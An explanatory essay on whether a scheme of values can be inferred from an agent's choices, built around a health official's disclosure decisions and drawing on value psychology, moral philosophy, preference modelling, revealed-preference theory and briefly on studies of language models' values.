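# Whether a Scheme of Values Can Be Read from an Agent's Choices

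## Values, priorities and choices

A scheme of values is the set of things that matter to an agent, together with their order of precedence. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long tried to infer this order from what people do, and researchers now try the same with language models. The inference takes several steps, any of which can fail: an observer sees a choice, infers what the agent preferred, infers which value took precedence in that preference, and assumes that the same value would take precedence elsewhere.

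Suppose the law lets a health department official decide whether to disclose a patient's record. Disclosing it would help other people protect themselves from the patient's disease, but the patient would lose some privacy. The official discloses the record during an epidemic, but in ordinary times she refuses to disclose a similar record about a similar patient.

Does she have one scheme of values, two, or none?

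Her two decisions are consistent with several explanations. She may have a single scheme in which the priorities depend on circumstances, with health first while a disease is spreading fast and privacy first otherwise. She may instead give health and privacy the same weights in both cases, and have sent the record in the epidemic because more people's health was at stake. Or she may have picked up one set of priorities in emergency work and another at her desk, and never asked how the two fit together. Or she may have no scheme at all, and have sent the record in the epidemic because her superior wanted it sent, and refused in the ordinary case because it was late on a Friday and refusing took less paperwork.

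Anyone can join two orderings with the word "unless", but the difference between one scheme and two shows in a case she has not yet met, such as a measles outbreak in a single school. If the epidemic mattered to her because of the danger to others, the same consideration bears on the measles, and someone who knew this could make a fair guess at what she would do. If she merely has two unconnected habits, neither covers the school, and there is no basis for a guess. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) make the general point about language models in *Incoherent Values?*. They argue that fitting a utility function (a numerical score that ranks options) to a fixed set of preferences is easier than showing that the preferences belong to values that carry over to new cases. They connect this with trust, because an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in the next is hard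 to rely on, however reasonable each choice looks by itself.

### The terms in the case

A *value* is something an agent treats as a lasting reason for choosing. The health of others and the patient's privacy are the official's values if she gives them weight from one decision to the next. Her wish to get home on Friday is also a reason, but probably not a lasting one.

A *preference* ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". In the epidemic, the official prefers disclosing this record to withholding it. Privacy is a reason for choosing one of these options, not an option itself. The encyclopedia also separates partial preferences, which rank options in one respect, from total preferences, which rank them overall. The official prefers withholding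 the record with respect to privacy and disclosing it with respect to health, and her total preference is to disclose it.

She needs a *priority* to combine the partial rankings into the overall one. A priority is the precedence of one value over another when she cannot fully serve both. It covers more cases than a preference does, since "disclose this record" applies only to that record's file, while "health before privacy" also applies to files she has never opened.

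Some authors discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold instead that people construct their overall preferences when asked, and that how the question is put influences the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that reasons come without fixed weights and that deciding partly consists of assigning them. If he was right, the official's first decision in the epidemic may have created her priority. In that case, an observer who took the decision as evidence of a priority she already had would be wrong about her past, but might still predict her later choices correctly.

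*Context* means the circumstances of a choice other than the options themselves, such as whether there is an epidemic, what office the agent holds, who is watching, and how the request is worded. Context and options can be hard to separate. The encyclopedia gives an example, essentially from the economist Amartya Sen, of a dinner guest who must choose between the last apple in the basket and nothing. She politely takes nothing, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her preference appears to reverse if an observer records the options as "apple" and "nothing", but her manners appear consistent if the observer describes the first option as "taking the last piece of fruit". Similarly, the official may regard disclosing a record to halt an epidemic and disclosing it to satisfy a routine request as different acts, so an observer must decide what counts as the same option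 before saying that the context changed her priorities.

A *value conflict* is a choice in which serving one value means serving another less well. Two values that conflict in one choice need not conflict in others. Health and privacy often favor the same choice, according to guidance on communicable diseases from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK. Patients who expect doctors to pass on their information may avoid seeking help or under-report their symptoms, according to the GMC's *Confidentiality*, so keeping that information private is often good for health.

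### Why only conflict reveals an order

Suppose the official can remove the patient's name without making the file less useful to the people who need it, and she sends the anonymised file. An official who cares far more about health than privacy would have done the same, and so would one who cares far more about privacy. Her choice therefore gives no evidence of which value she puts first.

More generally, suppose one option is better than another by *h* for other people's health and by *p* for the patient's privacy, and the two values have positive weights *a* and *b*. The option is better overall when *ah* + *bp* is greater than zero. If neither *h* nor *p* is negative and at least one is positive, this is true whatever the weights are, so no number of such choices can narrow them down. The weights matter only when *h* and *p* have opposite signs. The argument also holds if the values aren't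 added together. Someone who considers health first and uses privacy only to break ties sends the anonymised file, and so does someone who considers privacy first.

In *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017) call an option in a choice survey dominant if it is at least as good as every other option in every respect. They report that most analysts discard questions that contain a dominant option because they think the answers carry no information. Such questions are very common unless the survey's designers avoid them. With two options, two attributes and two levels of each attribute, 87.5 per cent of the possible questions contain a dominant option.

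The same figures apply to the official. Each of her two options can be good or bad for health and good or bad for privacy, which gives sixteen combinations. In fourteen of them, one option is at least as good as the other on both counts. In the other two, which differ only in which option is which, one option protects others and exposes the patient, while the other does the reverse. These combinations won't be equally common in practice, so it doesn't follow that one in eight of her real decisions is informative. But a long record of her behaviour could easily contain very few decisions that bear on her priorities.

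Refusals to disclose information can also mislead an observer about a doctor's values. The GMC advises doctors that they will rarely have good grounds for telling healthcare workers about a patient's infection against the patient's wishes if doing so would not change the risk of catching it, for instance because staff already take standard precautions. A doctor who stays silent in such a case protects the patient's privacy without endangering anyone's health, so the silence is not evidence that the doctor values privacy over health. The guidance also requires doctors to consider whether they can gain the benefit, or avoid the harm, without breaching privacy, and if not, what the smallest intrusion would be. Good practice therefore removes many of the conflicts from which an observer could infer a doctor's priorities.

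Choices that involve no conflict between values can still provide some evidence. Survey designers sometimes include a dominant option to check whether respondents are paying attention. If the official sent the named file when the anonymised one would have done equally well, it would suggest that she was careless, that the patient's privacy meant little to her, or that she had another value the observer had overlooked, such as speed. This is evidence about which values she has, but it does not rank two values that recommended the same thing.

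Conflict between values also matters for the agent. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values many of the later studies use, holds that people are rarely conscious of how values affect their everyday decisions. Schwartz (2022) writes that people become aware of their values when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish, and that the trade-off among the competing values guides what they do. If so, the official may handle most files without thinking of health or privacy, and she need not have decided which matters more until a file brings the two into conflict.

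Even then, one conflict reveals rather little. Her disclosure in the epidemic shows, at most, that this much protection for others outweighed this much loss of privacy on that occasion. It does not show that she would still have disclosed if the loss had been greater or the protection smaller.

### Having a scheme, describing it and finding it out

Someone who asks about the official's "real values" might be asking any of three questions:

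- Does she have a scheme of values at all?
- If she does, what is in it?
- Could an observer find out from her choices?

An agent's choices can conceal its scheme of values, and an observer can write down a scheme that fits the choices of an agent that has none. People easily confuse having a scheme with being describable by one, usually by taking a successful description of an agent's choices as proof that the agent has the scheme described.

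English health policy provides a real example of concealment. NHS Digital's *Control of patient information (COPI) notice* records that in March 2020 the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care required NHS Digital to share confidential patient information for COVID-19 purposes with organisations entitled to use it. Similar notices bound other organisations. The notices expired on 30 June 2022, and NHS England's *COPI Notice Exit Guidance* (2022) said that organisations should stop processing the data if they had no other legal basis for doing so. An official who shared records while the notices were in force and stopped when they lapsed would seem to decide just as the official in the opening case does, but her decisions may show only a willingness to follow the law. She could have strong convictions for or against privacy that never had a chance to affect what she did. For this reason,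 the opening case leaves the official legally free.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and read a scheme of values into choices that don't reflect one. If an official tosses a fair coin to decide each of two files, there is a one in four chance that she will disclose the file in the epidemic and refuse to disclose the one in ordinary times. The rule "health first in epidemics, privacy first otherwise" will then describe both decisions perfectly, even though she made them at random.

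Her scheme of values might also have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways in which a person's preferences can be incomplete. The person may have a ranking that reflection would bring out. She may be able to settle the matter in several ways, with nothing yet determining which. Or the considerations may lack a common basis for comparison, as when a person cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. An official with a gap of this last kind between health and privacy will still either send the file or not, and her decision will look the same from outside as one that followed from a ranking.

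Philosophers disagree about what a preference is, and how far the three questions differ depends on the answer. Behaviourists hold that preferences are only patterns in actual or potential choices, so having a preference is nearly the same as displaying it, given enough occasions. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so choices are only evidence of preferences. As the encyclopedia presents their view, machines, plants and institutions have no such states, although an observer can interpret their behaviour as choice. Functionalists identify a preference by the part it plays in evaluating options and motivating action, and count it as real if the best theory of the agent's behaviour must include it.

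The functionalist view suits an inquiry that covers people, animals and language models, because it does not require anyone to settle first which of them have minds. Its drawback is that whether an agent has a scheme then depends partly on what the theory is meant to explain. But it also makes the existence of a scheme partly an empirical question. Attributing a scheme to the official must achieve something that a bare list of her past decisions could not, such as predicting what she will do about the measles.

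### What she says and what she does

Suppose the observer gives up on files and asks her instead. She replies, "The patient's privacy comes first." Her conduct in the epidemic seems to contradict this, which could be taken to show that people's actions reveal what they really value.

That conclusion would be hasty, because her short answer may have given the rule and left out the exception. The GMC tells doctors that confidentiality is central to the trust between them and their patients, but that disclosure without consent may be justified in exceptional cases, if silence would expose others to a risk of death or serious harm. A doctor who says "confidentiality first" and then discloses in an epidemic may be following that guidance exactly.

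Her conduct can mislead too, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. This is one of the mentalists' main arguments against reducing preferences to choices. An observer can't infer how she ranks privacy from her sending the file if she thought it was already anonymised. Her refusal need not mean that she ranks health low if she thought disclosure would do little to slow the disease. No choice of hers could reveal some other preferences, such as her view on how another country should have handled its epidemic, so an observer would have to ask her about them.

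Asking people about their values also has weaknesses, since they like to say what the questioner will approve of. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) notes that relying on such self-reports leaves a persistent doubt about whether values influence behaviour at all. Schwartz, who has built much of his work on the assumption that they do, told the magazine *The Psychologist* that he still tends to be sceptical about the relation, partly because people associate different behaviours with the same value. For example, two officials may both sincerely say they put the patient's welfare first, but one withholds the record while the other sends it to a clinic that could treat him.

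Answering a question is also something a person does, in a context and before an audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways of taking the answer: as behaviour like any other choice, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. On either reading, neither her answer nor what she did with the file automatically overrules the other. Both are evidence, each prone to different errors, and a disagreement between them needs to be explained before anyone decides which to trust.

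The same disagreement appears in language models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' priorities on an abstract questionnaire built around Schwartz's ten values with the priorities they showed in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models generally gave less priority to abstract values concerned with the wider system and more to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand. Another model judged how strongly each value was expressed, so some of the shift could come from the measurement. Even if all of the shift is genuine, it does not show that only the conflicts reveal a model's values. The questionnaire covers how much each value matters, and an agent can answer that without giving anything up.

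## A scheme of values as an ordering that depends on context

In Schwartz's theory, the ordering of values belongs to the person, whatever the situation, so his questionnaires can measure how much someone values health without mentioning an epidemic. To him, values are beliefs about desirable goals that apply across many actions and situations, and people use them as standards for judging both. Each person ranks these values by relative importance, which is part of what distinguishes values from attitudes and norms.

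Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement have compatible aims, so one action often serves both. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as power does with universalism, his name for concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Circumstances matter in this theory mainly because they determine which values a choice engages. On this view, the official in the opening case had one ranking all along, and the epidemic engaged values that a routine request did not.

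If the ranking changes with the circumstances, she needs a different description. Several philosophers have supplied parts of one, mostly in work on other questions.

### What an agent values and what moves her

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) tries to explain how a person can act intentionally but not freely, as people with addictions or phobias sometimes seem to. He distinguishes what an agent values from what moves her. Her *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, yields judgments about what to do in the circumstances, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two systems overlap a great deal, but what moves her can differ from what she values.

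Sometimes people want things that they don't value at all. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player assigns no value to doing this, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. In other cases people do value what they want, but the want is stronger than the value warrants. Upbringing can also give people desires that don't match their values. A person who grew up thinking that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when she sees no justification for continuing her marriage. If she stays, an observer might credit her with a value she doesn't hold.

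Watson admits that valuing is hard to distinguish from wanting in terms of behaviour, because valuing something partly consists in wanting it, and wanting it means being disposed to try to get it. He suggests that an agent's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. But never feeling any inclination to act on an alleged value, even in suitable circumstances, would count against her having it. An official who says he values privacy but has never hesitated over a file is in roughly this position.

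The philosopher Adrian Piper objects, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that Watson gives no criteria for deciding whether these values are rational. Anyone who asks why a desire should have authority over the agent can ask the same about a value, so appealing to values doesn't end the regress. This objection is serious if the question is whether the official ought to follow her values. It matters less to an observer who only wants to know what they are, although without such criteria he can't identify them by checking which of her motives are rational.

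Watson calls it something of a fiction that most people have articulate conceptions of the good and coherent life plans, and he allows for conflicts that an agent cannot resolve. He also suspects that when the split between two standpoints is severe enough, having more than one amounts to having none. If he is right, an official whose emergency priorities and desk priorities were unrelated might be closer to having no scheme of values than to having two.

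### Why Rawls gives persons a scheme of ends

The political philosopher John Rawls uses a phrase closer to "scheme of values". In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1985) writes that a person's conception of the good normally includes a "more or less determinate scheme of final ends", meaning ends the person wants to realise for their own sake. It also includes attachments to other people, loyalties to groups, and a religious, philosophical or moral view of the world that gives the ends their significance. In a later restatement of the theory, Rawls describes the conception as an ordered family of ends and aims. People normally order them in light of a wider doctrine, such as a religion. He doesn't give a rule for how the order should vary with circumstances.

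Rawls makes the capacity for such a conception part of being a person because he understands society as a fair system of cooperation, which differs from people following orders from a central authority. Those who cooperate accept public rules, on terms that each can reasonably accept if the others do too, and each is pursuing some good of their own. They therefore need two capacities, which Rawls calls moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand the fair terms and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Someone without the second power could obey the rules but would have no ends of their own for the cooperation to advance.

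Rawls holds that citizens can revise their final ends and are not tied to any one scheme of them, so a change in someone's choices may reflect a change in her values. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his deepest commitments changed, but his legal identity did not. An official who discloses a record during an epidemic in March and refuses in July, after it has ended, may have a single ordering that puts health first only during epidemics, or she may have changed her mind in between. A second epidemic would help to distinguish the two. If she puts health first again, the single ordering is the better explanation, whereas a lasting change of mind would lead her to put privacy first.

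Rawls presents his account as a normative conception of citizens, drawn from democratic political thought rather than psychology, so it is not evidence that people actually have ordered ends. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system without sentience could in principle have both moral powers, although they don't believe any current system does. They also stress that these powers belong to an agent that persists and exercises them over time. A consistent ordering of values within one short exchange would fall well short of that.

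"Value scheme" is not an established term for a context-dependent ordering. Watson writes of a valuational system, Rawls of a scheme of final ends, and Schwartz of value priorities. Each covers part of the idea, but none includes a rule for how the order changes with context.

### How circumstances change the force of a reason

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), explained how a person can recognise the same duties everywhere and still act differently from case to case. He listed several *prima facie* duties, including keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make the act one's actual duty if nothing else morally important counted against it. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could help the victims of an accident on the way. Ross thought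 that the person should stop and help but that, because the promise still counts, they should also make it up to the friend.

Ross did not rank these duties in a fixed order. He thought that the duty not to harm people is generally more stringent than the duty to benefit them, but that no general rule settles every conflict. People have to judge the particular case, and they can be wrong. On this view, confidentiality counts against disclosure during the epidemic just as it does in ordinary times, but a stronger duty outweighs it. An observer might see signs of this if the official also tells the patient, or sends no more of the record than she has to.

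Jonathan Dancy went further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), arguing that a feature which is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But if the lender turns out to have stolen the book from a library, the borrower may have no reason to return it to the lender. The original reason is then absent rather than outweighed. Dancy also describes circumstances that strengthen or weaken a reason without being separate reasons.

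These possibilities correspond to different changes in the weights of the sum *ah* + *bp*, where *b* is the weight on the patient's privacy. An epidemic might make *b* smaller relative to *a*. If the patient has already published the diagnosis, *b* might fall to zero for that fact. If a reason reverses, its weight becomes negative. The earlier argument that only conflicts reveal priorities depends on both weights being positive, so an observer who relies on it must first establish that each value still counts in the usual direction.

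Dancy concluded that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that his view of reasons is compatible with principles, because a principle can include the conditions under which a reason holds, as in "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it." If the list of exceptions ends, someone could in principle write down the official's conditional ordering. If it never ends, she might judge new cases skilfully and consistently even though nobody, including her, could state the rule she follows.

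### Ways to write the ordering down

The simplest formal version is a weighted sum with fixed weights, where context matters only by changing the stakes. An extension lets the weights depend on context too. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) uses this method for simulated agents that decide whether to wear masks and give each other reasons for their decisions. Each agent has a separate set of weights for each context, and each set adds up to one. In the paper's example, an agent gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 in a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. To score an action, the agent multiplies the action's payoff for each value by that value's weight and adds the products.

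Suppose the official uses these weights, and that sending a record would produce a gain *g* for health and a loss *l* for privacy. In a pandemic she sends it if 0.6*g* is greater than 0.4*l*, so the gain must exceed two thirds of the loss. In normal times it must exceed one and a half times the loss. So the context changes her decision only when the gain is between these two thresholds. If the gain is three times the loss, she sends the record in either context. If most of her records were like that, she would seem to have fixed priorities.

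The weights also depend on the units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* points out that it makes little sense to ask whether pleasure or knowledge is better without specifying an amount of each. The same is true of health and privacy. If an analyst doubles all the numbers for privacy, the weight on privacy relative to health has to halve to produce the same choices. Weights of 0.6 on health and 0.4 on privacy therefore describe priorities only if the payoffs are already in comparable units.

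Weights make an ordering compensatory, since a large enough gain in privacy can outweigh any given loss to health. A lexicographic ordering rules this out. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) develops one for robots that can't satisfy all their values at once. The framework sorts the values into ranked sets and considers a lower set only when the sets above it don't determine which plan is better. Just counting the values that a plan satisfies would treat "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" as equally important.

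A fixed lexicographic ordering would not easily explain the official's choices. If she always put health first, she would disclose whenever doing so benefited health at all, so the epidemic's larger stakes couldn't explain why she refused in the ordinary case. She would need one lexicographic ordering for epidemics and another for other times.

Grandi and colleagues also add the agent's desires, placed at a level they call its degree of morality. At a low degree of morality, the desires rank above many of the values. Two robots with the same values in the same order could therefore behave differently because one ranks its desires above those values. This is close to Watson's gap between valuing and being moved, and it creates the same difficulty for anyone inferring values from behaviour alone.

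*Conditional preference networks*, or CP-nets, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues set out in *CP-nets* (2004), represent the conditions directly. A CP-net is a diagram of the features of an outcome, with an arrow from one feature to another when the preference over the second depends on the first. Each feature has a table that lists the preferences under each condition. The official's table for the record might contain the entry "if there is an epidemic, sending is better than withholding; otherwise, withholding is better", and another table might contain "if the record is sent, leaving out the name is better than including it". Each entry applies when everything else is equal.

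This last restriction limits what a CP-net can express. Suppose the tables say that more protection for health is better, other things being equal, and so is more privacy. They imply that an outcome that is good for both beats one that is bad for both, but they don't rank an outcome that is good for health and bad for privacy against the reverse. A choice between those two would reveal which value has priority. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2006), by Ronen Brafman, Carmel Domshlak and Solomon Shimony, adds statements that one feature matters more than another, and allows them to depend on a third feature, such as "Health matters more than privacy if there is an epidemic." This version can therefore express a conditional ordering of values as well as conditional preferences between options.

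### Motives that change and reasons that mention the context

All of these forms leave open how the context has its effect. Franz Dietrich and Christian List examined this in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016). Their model explains a choice in the following steps:

1. The context makes certain options available.
2. Each option has properties in that context. Some belong to the option itself, such as protecting other people. Others belong to the context, such as the presence of an epidemic, or to the relation between the two, such as being the last piece of fruit in the basket.
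3. Some of these properties motivate the agent in that context, and the agent disregards the others.
4. The agent compares bundles of motivating properties by a single ranking, which stays the same in every context.
5. The agent chooses an available option whose bundle ranks highest.

Context can affect the ordering at the third step by changing which properties motivate the agent. It can also affect the ordering because the properties that motivate her include facts about the context. The official's two decisions fit either explanation.

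| Explanation | What she compares in the epidemic | What she compares in ordinary times |
|---|---|---|
| Her motives change | Sending: protects others. Withholding: nothing that moves her | Sending: nothing that moves her. Withholding: keeps privacy |
| Her reasons mention the context | Sending: protects others, in an epidemic. Withholding: keeps privacy, in an epidemic | Sending: protects others. Withholding: keeps privacy |

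If her motives change with the context, she considers only public health during the epidemic and only privacy in ordinary times. She then needs only to prefer protecting others to not protecting them, and keeping her privacy to losing it. If instead her reasons mention the context, she always considers both values, along with whether there is an epidemic. The epidemic is a property of both options, so it can't favour either by itself, but it affects how their other properties compare, much as Dancy's intensifiers do.

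An observer could tell the explanations apart by letting her choose, during the epidemic, between sending a named file and an equally useful anonymised one. If privacy has stopped motivating her, she should be indifferent between them. If she still cares about privacy but ranks it below health, she should send the anonymised file.

The difference matters for trust as well as for explanation. The wording of a request can change someone's choice by drawing her attention from one property to another, even though nothing she regards as important has changed. Sen's polite dinner guest, by contrast, responds to a fact about the basket that he could give as his reason. But changing motives aren't always a defect. A judge who ignores inadmissible evidence in court and considers it at home is disregarding a property on purpose, because of the role.

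### When any behaviour fits

A conditional ordering becomes useless if every choice can count as its own context. Suppose an observer has ten of the official's decisions, all conflicts between health and privacy with similar stakes. He writes "health first" for every file she sent and "privacy first" for every file she withheld. The result fits perfectly, but the same method would have fitted the opposite decisions just as well. Dietrich and List's model doesn't prevent this by itself. The observer can say that only health motivated her whenever she sent a file, or he can add a property such as "being file number seven" and let it affect the ranking.

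One remedy is to limit the number of conditions. Ten decisions between two options can come out in 1,024 ways. If the observer names a single yes-or-no condition in advance, such as the presence of an epidemic, there are only four possible rules: health always first, privacy always first, health first only in epidemics, and privacy first only in epidemics. If the ten files include both situations, an official who decided by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 256 chance of fitting one of these rules. With three conditions there are eight combinations, and if all eight occur among the ten files, a quarter of all possible records fit some rule. Naming the condition in advance also matters, because an observer who picks the best of ten candidate conditions after seeing the decisions has up to 22 patterns available instead of four.

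This limit on length excludes a rule tailored to each file. It doesn't exclude "health first, except on Fridays", which is as short as the rule about epidemics. A rule's length also depends on vocabulary, since anyone can invent a single word for "in an epidemic, or on the third file of a Tuesday". The limit may also exclude too much, because a conscientious official could have a long list of sound exceptions, and if Dancy is right, that list may be endless.

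One test of whether a condition belongs to an agent's values is whether she could recognise it as a reason. The order in which a form lists the options fails this test, and so does the day being Friday, unless something about Fridays matters to her. Watson offers a way to apply the test. He contrasts a person who thinks it worthwhile to eat when hungry, even at times when he isn't hungry, with a person whose desire temporarily distorts what he judges to be good. The second person is likely to regret the influence once he is calm. An observer could ask the official in ordinary times what she thinks should happen to records in an epidemic. If she says that they should go to the people who need them, the condition plausibly belongs to her values, but if she says that she panicked last time, it doesn't.

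The test has two drawbacks. People can come up with respectable reasons afterward for things they did out of habit, so her agreement doesn't prove that the reason moved her. The test also makes the term "scheme of values" hard to apply to animals, which Watson assumes act from appetite and perhaps passion, without a valuational system. An experimenter might show that an animal's preferences change with context in an orderly way, but under this test the finding would be only about preferences.

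The observer can test his rule by predicting new choices. If he would have found some rule to fit any ten decisions, the one he found is not a reliable guide to the eleventh, and prediction exposes this whatever vocabulary he uses. Dietrich and List's approach is useful here because the new case should combine familiar properties in a new way, as the measles outbreak in a single school does. "Health first when a disease is spreading fast" and "health first when the government has declared an emergency" fit the official's past decisions equally well, but they may lead to different predictions about the school. The rule also has to predict better than a simple guess. If she discloses nine files in ten, an observer who always guesses "disclose" will be right 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the conditions her choices depend on.

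A rule can predict the official's choices without describing her values. If she refuses more often on Friday afternoons, the rule about Fridays will predict very well. An observer therefore needs to test both whether a rule predicts her choices and whether she would accept its conditions as reasons. The first test excludes rules that merely repeat the record, and the second excludes regularities that have nothing to do with what she values. The number of conditions matters mostly because long rules tend to predict badly. An observer has little reason to reject a long rule that keeps passing both tests.

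### When there is no order to find

The official may also have no ranking between her options in any context. Joseph Raz described a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose she ranks neither sending the file nor withholding it above the other. Someone then makes sending it slightly better by removing the patient's street address. If the two options had been equal, she should now rank sending the file higher. If she still ranks neither above the other, although she prefers the improved file to the original, the original options weren't equal.

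Philosophers disagree about what this result means. Raz took it as a sign that the options are incommensurable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome preferred to explain such cases by vagueness, as when it is unclear whether one person is balder than another.

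Health and privacy can still be comparable in some amounts. Hardly anyone would hesitate to reveal one trivial fact about a patient to save thousands of lives. The options are more likely to be incomparable when the stakes are closer. A range of weights can represent this. Suppose the official's values determine only that the weight on health is between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on privacy, and that she ranks one option above another only when it comes out ahead under every weight in the range. She will then send a record when the gain is more than one and a half times the loss, and withhold it when the gain is less than two thirds of the loss. Between those thresholds, her values don't rank the two options.

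These are the same thresholds that Tzeng and colleagues' two sets of weights produced. The records that would reveal a conditional ordering are therefore also the ones an official with a gap might either send or withhold. If she happened to send one during an epidemic and withhold one afterwards, she would look like someone whose priorities depend on the context. More decisions would help, because an official with a conditional ordering should keep sending such records in epidemics and withholding them at other times, while an official with a gap has no reason to. But an official with a gap might form a habit to avoid deciding afresh each time, and that habit could follow epidemics as regularly as a priority would.

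## Why the same choices fit different values

An observer who sees only which files an official sends can mistake her habit for a priority. Economists once had a similar problem with shoppers. They explained purchases by saying that people maximise their satisfaction, but their only evidence for this was the purchases themselves. In *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Paul Samuelson (1970) recalls that before the mid-1930s the theory came close to claiming only that "people do what they do". He wanted to know which purchases would prove the theory wrong.

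### What a test of consistency proves

Samuelson's method, *revealed preference*, compares what a buyer bought with what she could have bought. If she buys one basket when another would have cost less, she reveals that she prefers the first. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that her other purchases never reveal the opposite preference.

Suppose that on Monday bread costs 1 and milk costs 2, and a buyer buys one loaf and four bottles of milk. On Tuesday bread costs 2 and milk costs 1, and she buys four loaves and one bottle. She spends 9 each day. But Tuesday's basket would have cost only 6 on Monday, so she could have bought it and had 3 left for more of either good. If more is better, she must like Monday's basket more than Tuesday's. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost 6, so by the same argument she must like Tuesday's basket more, and no single ranking of baskets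 allows both.

Several explanations fit the violation. Her tastes may have changed overnight, or she may have misread the prices. She also bought more of whichever good was more expensive, so perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality. In that case she has a steady preference for good food, and the contradiction arises because the observer assumes that Monday's milk and Tuesday's milk are the same to her.

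The weak axiom also misses some inconsistencies. A buyer could reveal that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A without any two of her purchases contradicting each other. Samuelson suspected that the theory needed to exclude these longer cycles, but he couldn't prove that this would be enough. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, and economists call his stricter requirement the *strong axiom*.

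Sydney Afriat worked out in 1967 what passing such a test proves. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) presents his theorem using the *generalised axiom*, which allows cycles of indifference but no cycle that contains a strict preference. A finite list of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if there is at least one utility function that rises when the basket grows and that scores each purchase at least as high as any other basket the buyer could have afforded.

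That at least one utility function fits the buyer's choices is a weak conclusion. Suppose she instead buys seven loaves and one bottle on Monday, and one loaf and seven bottles on Tuesday. Each basket costs 9 on the day she buys it, and the other would have cost 15. She passes the test, but only because she could never afford the basket she didn't take. With *b* for loaves and *m* for bottles, Afriat's construction gives a utility function that scores any basket by the smaller of two numbers, *b* + 2*m* − 9 and 2*b* + *m* − 9. Her two baskets both score zero. If the analyst adds 1 to the second number, Tuesday's basket scores higher. If he adds 1 to the first instead, Monday's does. All three functions fit both purchases, but they rank the two baskets differently.

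The shape of the function can also mislead. By Afriat's theorem, whenever any such function fits the purchases, a concave one also fits. A concave function never scores a half-and-half mixture of two baskets below the average of their scores, so the purchases of a buyer who dislikes mixtures may fit a function that favours them. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) points out that some buyers satisfy the weak axiom without maximising any utility function. It represents such a buyer by a separate "local" utility function for each comparison of two options, and these functions fall well short of a scheme of values.

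The test also assumes that more is better. Without some such restriction, Dziewulski and colleagues note, any list of purchases fits a buyer who is indifferent between all baskets. The assumption is reasonable for groceries, but no close equivalent holds for the official's files, because neither more disclosure nor less is better in general. An observer therefore has to assume something about what the official cares about before testing her consistency.

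Even a utility function that fits all the official's choices may only summarise her conduct. Samuelson observed that a falling apple follows the path that minimises a certain mathematical quantity, and that physicists find this description useful although nobody thinks the apple deliberates. People do deliberate, but the official's utility function might still not reveal her reasons. Suppose it scores sending an anonymised file at 3, sending a named one at 2 and withholding the file at 1. These scores could fit an official who cares about patients' privacy or one who cares only about avoiding complaints.

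### When the menu changes the option

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He gives the example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple but would take one if there were more fruit. The guest chooses nothing over the apple in the first case and the apple over nothing in the second. This violates the weak axiom, but the guest's manners explain both choices, so the example is a direct counterexample to the axiom as a test of rationality.

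*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she prefers going to staying at home. When the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, she stays at home. She has learned something about the acquaintance from the larger menu, whereas the guest in the apple example learns nothing new about the fruit. The official might react to a menu in the same way. She is about to send a file to a clinic when she notices that the clinic's form also has a box for passing it to an insurer. She leaves that box empty, but she withholds the file because she no longer trusts the clinic, and her priorities may not have changed.

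Bossert and Suzumura propose repairing the test by listing the options that a norm forbids on each menu. An agent then passes if a single preference relation explains her choices among the permitted options. The polite guest passes because the norm forbids the apple only when it is the last piece of fruit.

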